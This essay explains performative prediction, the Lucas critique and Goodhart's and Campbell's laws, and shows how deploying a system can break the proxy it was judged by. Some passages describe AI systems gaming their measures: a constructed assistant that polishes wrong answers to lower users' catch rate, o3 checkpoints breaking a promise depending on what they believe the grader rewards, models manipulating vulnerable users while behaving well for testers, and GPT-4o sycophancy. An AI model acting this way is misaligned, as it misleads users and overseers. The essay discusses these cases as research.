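# Performative prediction and the Lucas critique: how deploying a system changes the conditions its proxy depends on

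## How deployment can break the proxy a system was built on

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict once people act on them. The Lucas critique, an older argument from economics, holds that a pattern in past data can disappear when a government starts to rely on it, because people adjust to the policy. Both apply to systems built on a proxy, a measurable stand-in that developers use because they can seldom measure what they want directly. Developers build the system to score well on the proxy, check the score and release the system. If the release then changes how people behave, the score may stay high even though it no longer reflects what the developers wanted to measure.

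Take a constructed example. A company runs an assistant that answers factual questions, and it judges the assistant by how often users accept the answers. What the company wants is correct answers. Suppose that a share q of the answers is wrong, that users always accept a right answer, and that they catch a wrong one, and reject it, with chance v. Users then reject a share qv of all answers, so the acceptance rate is

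1 − qv.

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, so q = 0.10. If users catch nine in ten of the errors (v = 0.9), they accept 91% of the answers. If they catch only three in ten (v = 0.3), they accept 97%, although the share of correct answers is still 90%. The share of answers that are wrong but accepted, q(1 − v), rises from 1% to 7%. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate and assumed that users were checking as carefully as before would solve 1 − 0.9q = 0.97 and conclude that the error rate had fallen from 10% to about 3%.

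The goal is what the makers or users of a system want from it, which in this example is correct answers. The proxy is the acceptance rate, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal when someone trains, selects or judges the system. The chance v is called the catch rate, and a wrong answer that gets through is called an escaped error.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the code editor Cursor uses this proxy, training its suggestion model directly on whether programmers accept or reject what it offers. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This probably helps programmers, who complain that bad suggestions distract them, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how much of the accepted code was correct.

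The formula leaves out that real users also reject some good answers. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave university students eight AI suggestions each for revising a short proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who did not have to explain their decisions accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Students who had to write a reason for every decision accepted 41% and 86%. The catch rate was therefore about 0.35 without written reasons and 0.59 with them, for the same kinds of error. Overall acceptance was about 73% and 64%, so a team that picked the design with higher acceptance would have let more errors through. If users accept only a share a of the right answers, the formula becomes a(1 − q) + q(1 − v), and a fall in the catch rate v still raises acceptance by q times the fall.

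There is also no guarantee that v will correct itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people who never learned the correct answers came to agree with an always-wrong assistant about as often as with an always-right one (48% and 38% of the time, respectively).

### Changes that would have come anyway, and changes the system causes

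A data distribution is the mix of cases a system meets, including how often each kind occurs. For the assistant, it covers the questions, the people who ask them and what those people do with the answers. A test estimates how well the system does on the distribution the test data came from. The estimate is less reliable the more that distribution differs from the one the system meets later.

Some mismatches are not caused by the system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash-prediction algorithm that learned from summer data and then meets snowy roads. They contrast this with shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. This second kind, deployment-induced shift, is a change in data or behaviour caused by the system's own use, such as users checking less because the assistant is usually right.

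The makers can prepare for snow by waiting for winter, collecting data and testing again before release. They can't prepare this way for a shift caused by deployment, because the data do not exist until people use the system, and a revised system may change the data again.

Such a shift can happen without anyone changing their habits. Krueger and his co-authors separate a change in who the users are from a change in how a given user responds, and both can affect the assistant's acceptance rate. Suppose half the questions come from careful users with a catch rate of v = 0.9 and half from trusting users with v = 0.3. The average catch rate is 0.6 and acceptance is 0.94. If the errors annoy the careful users enough that they leave, acceptance rises to 0.97, even though the remaining users behave exactly as before.

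Predictions that people act on can move their own accuracy in either direction. A self-fulfilling prediction makes itself more accurate by being acted on. The standard example comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*: a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely. Put constructed numbers on it. The applicant would default with chance 12% at the ordinary rate, the model says 20%, and the dearer loan pushes the chance up to 20%. The model now looks perfectly accurate, and the bank has made a riskier loan than it needed to. (The push can also overshoot. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the higher rate may leave the model underestimating the risk.)

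A self-negating prediction becomes less accurate because people act on it. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation system shows drivers leaving a concert the fastest way home. So many of them take that route that it becomes congested and is no longer the fastest.

Accuracy is itself a proxy in these cases, and it can mislead in both directions. The bank's model becomes more accurate while the bank's loans get worse. Krueger and his co-authors mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the collisions, so its predictions turn out wrong, and judging it by accuracy would penalise it for preventing crashes.

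As Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, the environment can change without anyone manipulating anything. The drivers only wanted to get home, and the assistant's users are not trying to fool a metric when they stop double-checking. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers only some of these cases, such as loan applicants who rearrange their finances to improve their scores.

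### Why testing cannot tell pursuit of the proxy from pursuit of the goal

The changes described so far are in people's behavior. Another difficulty lies in the system itself, which can behave as its makers intend without aiming at what they intend. A system's aim here means whatever its outputs would follow if the proxy and the goal diverged. Having an aim in this sense doesn't imply wishes or awareness.

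Suppose one version of the assistant pursues correct answers and another pursues acceptance. For each answer, both can put spare effort into either checking facts, which cuts the error rate from 0.10 to 0.08, or polish, such as a confident tone and tidy citations, which leaves the error rate unchanged and makes errors harder to see. Before release, testers have an answer key, so they catch every error however polished it is, and v = 1. Checking facts then earns acceptance of 0.92 and polish earns 0.90, so both versions check facts and their test records match answer for answer. More test questions would not distinguish them, because checking facts is the best choice for both whenever testers mark with a key.

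After release, users have no answer key. Suppose their v starts at 0.9 and polish lowers it to 0.6. Checking facts now scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.928, while polish scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.94. The version that pursues acceptance switches to polish, and the other keeps checking facts. The switch happens only if the system keeps learning from what users accept or can tell users from testers. Many current systems do at least one of these.

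The best direct evidence that trained models can differ in this hidden way comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The proxy there is the verdict of a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning (training by reward). While the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's verdict and a model that pursues the intended objective behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of the same model on invented documents, some implying that the grader rewards finishing the task at the expense of honesty and others implying the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety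 training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents favored finishing the task and 9% when they favored honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. These were training snapshots with planted beliefs, so the rates are weak evidence about any released product. They do show that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards, and that this dependence can grow during training.

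Systems far too simple to have beliefs about a grader can fail in a similar way. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin had instead learned to run to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as learning to pursue a goal that earns high reward in the training environments but not outside them. Ordinary predictors have a related problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compared predictors that scored equally well on held-out data, meaning data kept back from training. Some differed only in the random seed that set their starting point. The predictors behaved differently under stress tests, which probe behaviour on specially chosen inputs.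 This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. A training process that uses only the held-out score returns one of these predictors more or less at random.

A change in users alone can make a system behave differently in deployment than in testing. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. A random panel of 50 testers from such a population would include no vulnerable users about 36% of the time, and a panel that included one would still show a good average.

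A/B tests on real users can miss a proxy that breaks after deployment. In these tests, developers give a small group the new version and compare its reactions with everyone else's. This helps with one weakness of laboratory testing, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." But an A/B test usually measures the proxy, and does so early. In the constructed example, a trial in the first week would find v = 0.9 and no sign of a problem.

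OpenAI ran into the first of these limits in April 2025, after updating its GPT-4o model using, among other changes, a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, though some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway, found that it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and began withdrawing it within days. Because user approval was used both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it, the A/B test missed the same problem as the training. There is no sign that the users themselves had changed. Their approval was already a poor proxy before launch, and a test for sycophancy could have shown this. The same test would not detect a proxy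 that becomes unreliable only because the system is released.

### The judgement to make, and two traditions that help with it

Someone who has to approve such a system must therefore judge, before and after release, whether the proxy will keep tracking the goal. The first step is to list the people who will respond to the system and how they might respond. The next is to find quantities that stay the same when they do, such as the effort it takes a user to check an answer, and then to model how people will respond and how strongly. If the makers will retrain the system on the data it produces, they need to know whether repeated retraining will settle on a stable system, and whether that system will be good. The assessment also needs a separate forecast of how much users will check answers, including what happens when a system learns from people who check less and less. After release, somebody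 has to keep measuring the goal itself, at least on a sample.

Economists identified the general problem first. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true under fairly mild conditions. The most relevant version for judging a proxy came in 1976, when Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy, because people's decision rules shift with the policy. Much the same applies to a good test score before release, which doesn't show that the proxy will still hold once people respond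 to the system.

Machine learning took up the question much later. Its standard theory assumed that the process generating the data does not depend on the model, and practitioners retrained when they saw their data drift. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) brings Lucas's argument to this audience and warns that researchers who embrace models of changing systems will "inevitably relearn these cautionary lessons". The formal theory dates from a paper that Perdomo and colleagues first circulated in 2020, which let the data depend on the deployed model and asked when repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the data resulting from its own deployment. Economists working after Lucas mostly looked for features of people that a new policy does not change, whereas the machine-learning theory requires only a limit on how strongly people respond, not an account of why they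 respond as they do.

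## Listing who will respond to the system, and how

In the constructed example, the acceptance rate tracks correct answers only while several conditions hold, one of which is that users keep checking as carefully as before. Most such conditions hold because particular people behave in a particular way, and those people may not know that anything depends on them. The first step is therefore to list each condition that links the proxy to the goal, the people who keep it true, and any reason the new system gives them to act differently. They may gain something by changing, such as a cheaper loan, or save something, such as ten minutes of checking. Conditions that don't depend on anyone, like the weather in the crash-prediction example, belong on a separate list.

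Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends a similar exercise called pre-gaming: before adopting a metric, imagine how people could game it, and design the incentives to prevent that. The list here also needs to include people who can break a proxy without meaning to. For the question-answering assistant, it might start like this.

| What has to stay true | Who keeps it true | What the assistant gives them reason to do |
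|---|---|---|
| Web pages that the assistant draws on inform readers honestly | Publishers and sellers | Write pages that get their product recommended |
| Acting on an answer does not make it false | Users who follow the advice | Crowd into the "quiet" café it names |
| The same mix of people asks the questions | Careful and trusting users | Leave after a few bad answers, if they are the careful ones |
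| Users check as hard as before | Every user | Skip checks that seldom find anything |

Each row describes a different channel through which a release can break a proxy, and all four have cases outside the constructed example.

### People game the measure

The oldest warnings concern people who can influence the number that others judge them by. The American social scientist Donald Campbell gave the classic statement in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He made two claims, which people now combine as Campbell's law. The more that decision-makers use a quantitative indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

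Campbell's clearest case comes from Texarkana, where schools hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and tied their pay to gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items from the final test. Campbell also described police departments that were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. He also cited Jerome Skolnick's finding that burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The clearance rate rose and justice got worse, so this case supports both of Campbell's claims. In the Soviet Union, a nail factory would make the largest nails if its target was set by weight and the smallest if it was set by number. Campbell admitted that most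 of his evidence was anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

Work by Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, and a colleague suggested that the amount of money people wanted to hold depended in a stable way on incomes, prices and interest rates. If so, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, and it used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that his equation for broad money, which counts interest-bearing deposits as well as cash, then broke down "within a couple of years of being estimated".

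In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche, a researcher at the Bank, reported that an equation fitted to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 underpredicted the growth of broad money in nine of the next ten quarters. In eight of them, the shortfall was more than twice the equation's standard error, a measure of its typical error. Hacche's main explanation was that banks, freed by the reform, had begun to bid against each other for large deposits, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold. When he added the interest rate on such deposits to the equation, it explained the later figures better. Critics blamed loose monetary policy instead, and Goodhart attributes a large part of the breakdown, but not all of it, to the change in the banks' behaviour.

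Goodhart turned the experience into a footnote, which he later called jocular, in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he gave at a 1975 conference in Australia. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original warning that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, about a measure that becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paraphrase.

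Goodhart's law originally concerned a relationship that policymakers use to forecast and control. In the 1971 case, banks competed for deposits because the reform let them, and no one needed to cheat. Campbell wrote about people under pressure, and he added that the activity gets worse along with the number used to measure it. Campbell probably came first, since he presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's conference. The published text dates from December 1976. Manheim also gives him priority and treats the two as independent discoveries.

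The Bank of England later faced a problem closer to Campbell's cases. At the end of 1973 it introduced the corset, a limit on the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits, and over time the banks learned to route business around it. By 1980 the government had made broad money an official target. When the Bank lifted the corset that summer, Goodhart and his colleagues expected the returning business to add a little over 2% to broad money in one month, but broad money rose by nearly 5%.

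Computer scientists study gaming under the name strategic classification. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) sets out the usual model. A decision-maker announces a scoring rule, and each person responds by reporting whatever features bring the largest benefit after subtracting the effort and expense of changing them. The true outcome, such as whether the person would repay a loan, stays the same.

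In the simplest case, which Perdomo and colleagues use for loan applicants, the benefit is linear and the cost is quadratic. Write θ for the deployed system, here the weights that a lender puts on an applicant's features x, so that the predicted risk of default is θ·x plus a constant. An applicant who reports x′ instead of x gains θ·(x − x′) from the lower score and pays |x′ − x|²/(2ε), where ε is larger the cheaper it is to change a feature. The net gain is greatest when one more small change would cost as much as it brings in. Setting the derivative to zero gives −θ − (x′ − x)/ε = 0, and so

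x′ = x − εθ.

Suppose a lender predicts default risk as 0.5x − 0.10, where x is the share of a credit limit that an applicant has used. An applicant at x = 0.80 gets a prediction of 30%. Suppose that this is also the true risk, and that ε = 0.4. The applicant then moves to 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60, perhaps by paying down the card with a relative's money the day before the lender looks and returning the money afterwards. The prediction falls to 20%, but the true risk is still 30%. The applicant gains 0.10 from the lower prediction and gives up 0.2²/0.8 = 0.05 to make the move, so the move is worthwhile. If the lender doubled the weight to 1, the applicant would move twice as far and the prediction would drop by 0.40 instead of 0.10. Putting more weight on a feature therefore leads to more gaming, as Campbell claimed.

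If every applicant had the same ε, the lender could correct the scores by adding 0.10 to each, because the ranking would not have changed. The ranking can change when some applicants can move more easily than others. A second applicant with x = 0.70 has a true risk of 25%. With ε = 0.1, this applicant moves only to 0.65 and scores 22.5%, so the lender ranks the safer applicant as the riskier of the two.

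Most of this literature assumes that people know the rule exactly and choose the best response to it. Podimata calls the assumption of exact knowledge far from the truth. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying the most exposed features than for predicting what any one applicant will do.

Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, worked out what happens when a lender re-estimates its model after borrowers have responded to it. In their set-up, the chance of repayment depends on a + bx, where x is a borrower's true feature, and the lender estimates a and b from past borrowers who had not been scored. It then publishes a model with those coefficients, and new borrowers inflate the value of x that the lender sees, at some cost. If b is above zero, meaning that the feature does predict repayment, the new estimates must show a lower intercept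 a, a lower slope b, or both. The estimates stay the same only if b was zero, in which case the feature was useless. A coefficient that never changes may therefore mean that borrowers can't manipulate the feature, or that the feature never predicted repayment.

The slope can even rise, as it did in their calculations with quadratic costs, where the intercept dropped to compensate. This happens because weaker borrowers have the most to gain and so inflate their figures the most, which narrows the spread of reported figures. A lender who watched only the slope might conclude that the feature had become more informative.

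### Decisions change the outcome

A prediction can also come true, or fail, because of what professionals do with it. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), gives the example of a hospital mortality model that doctors consult when judging whether further treatment is futile. A high predicted risk can lead them to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

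A made-up example shows how this can hide an error. A model gives 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, but with full treatment only 70 would die. Doctors can't tell which patients would survive, and they withdraw treatment from 80 of them, who all die. Of the other 20, 14 die. The hospital records 94 deaths, so the model looks accurate, and even seems to underestimate the risk slightly, although 24 of the dead would have survived with full treatment. Nobody can identify those 24 from the records, because nobody observed what would have happened if they had been treated. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will predict an even higher risk of death for similar patients.

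The other example is a model that flags patients likely to be readmitted to hospital soon after discharge. Staff arrange follow-up care for those patients, which prevents some of the readmissions. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of readmission without follow-up, and follow-up prevents half of the readmissions. Only 20 patients return, so the model seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. A manager who judged it by accuracy alone might drop it, or retrain it until these patients no longer qualified for follow-up, and readmissions would go back to 40.

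For this channel, the makers need to list the staff who act on the output and find out what those staff will do differently because of it. Their response can be less dramatic than withdrawing treatment. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes a prosecutor's office that uses a score to decide which cases to work on first. The score influences which witnesses the office interviews and what evidence it analyses, and so how strong each case becomes. The paper also describes a system for predicting which HIV patients will drop out of care, where the clinic's outreach becomes part of the patient histories that train the next model. A third example is systems that score police officers for the risk of a serious incident, where the whole purpose is to change behaviour.

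More than one group can respond to the same system. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra care might exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview. Both this gaming and the hospital's extra care would then affect how well the model predicts readmission.

### The system changes who is in the data

Campbell's paper describes this happening in employment offices, without a computer. Staff whose managers rated them by how many people they placed in jobs concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as creaming. The number of placements then depended on whom the office served as well as on how good its service was.

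Lenders do something similar whenever they learn only from the loans they make. Suppose two groups of 500 applicants each have a true default rate of 10%, but the model predicts 10% for one group and 20% for the other. The lender approves anyone with a predicted rate below 15%. It lends only to the first group, observes defaults of about 10%, and finds its model almost perfectly accurate. It never discovers its mistake about the second group because nobody in that group gets a loan. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related loop in which a group's share of the training data shrinks with each round of decisions and can fall to zero.

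When a product is open to anyone, people choose whether to use it, like the careful users who stopped asking the assistant questions, which raised its acceptance rate. The makers can usually count the people who left, but they can't easily count those who heard about the product and never tried it. A test on current users will miss both groups.

### Users change their own effort

Developers may find the response in the last row of the table the hardest to notice, because the people concerned just do a bit less than they used to. Mortgage lending is a well-studied example. A loan officer can learn things about a borrower that never reach the scoring model, such as whether the story about a new job makes sense. Economists call this soft information. As lenders sold more of their loans on to investors, a practice called securitisation, they had less reason to collect it. Gamba and Hennesy cite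 2010 work by Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig, who showed that default estimates from earlier data then come out too low. This can happen even if borrowers report every figure honestly, because a more careful person had also looked at the earlier loans.

The assistant's users do the same kind of unrecorded work when they check an answer. Lenders did less of it because they could pass the losses to somebody else. Users are normally the ones harmed by a wrong answer, but they do less of it because checking takes time and, with an error rate of one in ten, nine checks in ten find nothing. Small changes in what a product asks of people can have a large effect on how carefully they check, as with the students who caught more flawed suggestions when they had to write down their reasons.

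### Failures that need nobody to respond

A system can disappoint after release even if nobody reacts to it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures now grouped under Goodhart's law into four kinds, and two of them arise from selection alone.

The simplest kind of proxy failure is called regressional. A proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score also selects for favourable noise. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the assistant, and chance affects the test scores as much as real differences in quality. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a version that scores two points above the average is on average only one point better. Its score will drop after release even if no user changes. In the extremal kind, selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its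 design limit will mislead anyone looking for the windiest sites.

A causal failure requires the person in charge to act on the system, not just choose among cases. For example, someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to put windmills changes the wind by building many of them in one place. An adversarial failure requires another agent with different goals, and Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category.

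Gaming by loan applicants is adversarial, but the other channels fit the scheme less neatly. Users who stop checking seem closer to the windmill case, since the release itself changes the relationship that the makers measured. But the windmill case needs no reaction from anyone, while this change happens through people's behavior. Scoring the chosen version again on fresh data removes most of the regressional error, and testing in the range where the system will operate can expose an extremal error, but neither test will show what people do once they have the system.

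### Why some measures hold up

However, many of the measures that companies, hospitals and schools use remain informative even though people have good reason to game them. Manheim credits the spread of measurement with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education. Goodhart's 1975 wording, that the regularity will tend to collapse, is therefore easier to defend than his 1997 version, that it "will collapse".

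Some of the evidence for the objection is weaker than it looks. Hacche's equation for narrow money, which left out the deposits that banks were bidding for, missed significantly in only two of the same ten quarters. But the Bank preferred broad money as its guide, so the narrow measure was under little pressure. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern across developed countries between 1972 and 1974, when the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen. The cost-of-living index is better evidence, because Campbell thought it relatively immune to distortion although it was already a regular part of political decisions.

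The most important factor seems to be whether people can change the measure without changing the outcome it stands for. Podimata distinguishes causal features, which change the true outcome when a person changes them, from features that are only correlated with it. A student who studies harder to pass an admission threshold becomes a better candidate, while one who switches schools to get a higher class rank does not. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and then starts grading on the number of questions. The students will ask more questions, many of which will waste everyone's time.

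A measure that people could fake may remain predictive if faking it is too difficult or expensive, which corresponds to a small ε. Gaming also does little harm when everyone does it to the same degree. Gamba and Hennessy found that if each borrower can inflate the feature only by a fixed amount, and the feature predicts repayment strongly enough that all of them do so, lowering the model's intercept fully restores its accuracy.

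It also helps if the people who produce the number have no stake in it. Police officers recorded the complaints used to calculate their own clearance rate, whereas an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were doing at Texarkana. But safeguards have limits, as Campbell observed in Chicago, which took elaborate precautions with its elections and few with its census, yet people trusted the census more. He thought this was justified because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. Campbell also expected that using several imperfect indicators together would reduce the problem, though he noted that another critic of performance measures doubted it.

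The acceptance rate has few of these protections. A user can accept a wrong answer, accepting takes less effort than checking, and users differ widely in how much they check. Users produce the rate by clicking, and their checking keeps it meaningful, but nobody has told them that the company relies on them to check.

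## Finding what stays fixed when people respond: the Lucas critique

A list of the people who will respond to a system shows where its proxy could fail, but not how large the changes will be. To forecast that, the system's makers need facts about those people that its release won't change.

Economists ran into this problem while advising governments. By the early 1970s they had large statistical models of the economy, fitted to past data, and they tested proposed policies by simulating them in the models. Lucas's 1976 paper criticized these simulations.

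### Decisions depend on the policy

In Lucas's account, the standard method starts from an equation for how the economy moves from one period to the next:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), b, shock).

Here y(t) is the state of the economy, including output and prices, and x(t) is the policy, such as this year's tax rates. The shock is random variation. The term b is a set of numbers describing how people behave, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists chose the form of F, estimated b from past data and then held b fixed. To compare two policies, they put each planned series of x into the equation and judged which predicted outcome was better.

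But b summarises decisions that people make with the future in mind. Suppose that households spend 90% of what they take to be their long-run income. In the past, their incomes have mixed lasting changes with one-off ones, so they have sensibly treated any rise as partly temporary. An economist who relates spending to current and past incomes finds a pattern that predicts well. The government then announces a permanent payment of $1,000 a year. Knowing it is permanent, households spend $900 more in the first year. The fitted equation still reflects the old mix of income changes, so it predicts only $387 more, given a discount factor of 0.95 and weights on past incomes that fall by 40% for each year back. The forecast catches up after some years in this case, but Lucas showed that it can stay wrong permanently if the payment grows every year.

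His alternative was to treat a policy as a rule instead of a list of future actions:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, shock).

The parameters λ describe the rule, for example how much a central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up by a point. The economy then follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), b(λ), shock).

Lucas himself wrote θ(λ) for b(λ). A change in λ changes the policy actions x, and it also changes how people behave. The standard method includes only the change in x. What the economist has to estimate is the function b(λ), which gives people's behaviour under each possible rule. (The distribution map D(θ), which assigns to each deployed system the data that its use brings about, is the machine-learning counterpart.)

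### Why good forecasts were no defence

The models Lucas criticized forecast the next few quarters well, and he expected their forecasts to improve. On the standard view, this accuracy was also evidence that the models' simulations were reliable. If F is right and b never changes, small errors over one quarter imply reliable results over many years.

In practice, forecasters allowed for changes in b. They mostly ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and lowered an equation's constant when the equation had recently predicted too high. Lucas described this practice with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which b takes a small random step each period. Suppose the share of extra income that households spend moves by about 0.01 a quarter. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating it will be off by about 0.01 next quarter, but over 100 quarters the typical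 drift is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, and it keeps growing without limit. So equations can have an excellent short-term forecasting record and still produce worthless long-run simulations.

Lucas thought much of this drift came from people adapting to changes in the policies and other conditions they were trying to forecast. Some changes in b are immediate. If a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, households cut their spending by less than their income falls, so even next quarter's forecast is wrong.

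The same applies to the company with the question-answering assistant. If it audits a sample of answers every week and updates its estimate of the catch rate v, it will predict next week's escaped errors accurately, but those accurate predictions are poor evidence about v after a major release.

### Inflation that surprises nobody

Lucas's most influential example was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Since the mid-1950s, the main econometric models had implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas built a small model that reproduces the pattern, but in which higher inflation does not permanently lower unemployment.

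In this model, sellers trade in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of its own good but not the general price level. Producing more is worthwhile if its own price has risen relative to other prices, but not if all prices have risen together. The seller has to guess which has happened from its own price alone.

Write p for the general price level and p̄ for the level that sellers expected, both in logarithms. Let σ² be the variance of p around p̄, and τ² the variance of each market's own price around the general level. When a seller's price is higher than expected, the best guess is that a share

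w = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the surprise is specific to that market. If s measures how strongly sellers respond to a better relative price, then averaging over all the markets gives

output − normal output = s·w·(p − p̄).

If τ² = 1, then w is 0.8 when the general price level is fairly predictable (σ² = 0.25) and 0.2 when it is erratic (σ² = 4).

Now let s = 1, and suppose inflation has averaged 2% a year with σ² = 0.25. An economist who plots output against inflation finds that each extra point of inflation goes with 0.8% more output, and the pattern holds year after year. The government permanently raises inflation to 5%, expecting 2.4% more output. Once sellers expect 5%, p equals p̄ on average and output returns to normal. The government could try to keep surprising people, but then σ² rises. At σ² = 4, each point of surprise inflation yields only 0.2% more output.

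Adding past inflation to the equation, a common test for a permanent trade-off, doesn't fix the problem. Suppose half of any rise in inflation carries over into the next year. The fitted coefficients on current and past inflation add up to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which looks like a lasting gain, even though permanently higher inflation still produces no gain.

Lucas expected s to be fairly stable, since it reflects things like how easily producers can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for τ² to vary with policy. But policy does determine p̄ and σ², and the slope the economist measured depends on σ² as well as on s and τ².

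### A tax credit that comes and goes

The investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment, shows that the standard method can also underestimate a policy's effect. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how such tax changes affected investment, assuming that firms expected each change to be permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they invest now instead of later.

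A firm buys a machine for $100 and could sell it a year later. The cost of having the machine for that year is the price the firm paid, plus the cost of capital on that price, minus the machine's resale value. Lucas used a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. With a 10% tax credit, the firm pays $90. A credit the next year would lower the old machine's resale value, because a buyer could get a new one for less.

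| What the firm expects | Price plus 14% | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit in either year | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Credit in both years | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| Credit now, none next year | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| No credit now, credit next year | $114.00 | $76.50 | $37.50 |

The standard method measures the effect of a permanent credit, which lowers the cost by $2.90. If the credit reliably alternates between on and off, the cost is $19.90 lower in a year with it than in a year without it, about seven times as much. Lucas thought it more realistic that the credit would be off for five years on average and then on for one. A firm buying in an off year then has a one-in-five chance of a credit next year, so its expected cost is $30.70. That is $13.10 more than in a credit year, or about 4.5 times the standard estimate.

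In his model, the amount of capital that firms want changes in proportion to this cost, so the same ratios hold for investment. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and said that realistic delays would probably lower the 4.5 figure somewhat. Hall and Jorgenson's method would have been right for firms that believed the credit was permanent. The machines and the tax code are the same in both cases, and only firms' expectations differ.

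### Separating the structural from the reduced-form

A reduced-form relationship is a regularity observed under one policy or system, and it may not hold if that policy or system changes. Examples are the slope of the Phillips curve and the response of investment to past tax credits. A structural quantity, such as the rate at which machines wear out, is a feature of people or technology that stays the same when the policy or system changes.

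To apply the distinction, the makers can return to the list of conditions that keep the proxy linked to the goal. For each condition, they write down the decision that keeps it true and everything the person making that decision considers. They then ask which of these considerations would change if the person learned that the system had changed. They estimate the ones that would stay the same, put in new values for the others, and work out what the person would now decide.

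In the running example, the catch rate v is reduced-form. Suppose a new version halves the error rate q from 0.10 to 0.05, and users of the old version catch nine errors in ten. If the company holds v at 0.9, it forecasts that escaped errors will fall from 1% of answers to 0.5%. But v was measured on users who had learned that one answer in ten was wrong. If v drops to 0.6 as users find fewer errors, escaped errors rise to 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, twice the old figure. The acceptance rate still rises from 91% to 97%, above the 95.5% the company forecast.

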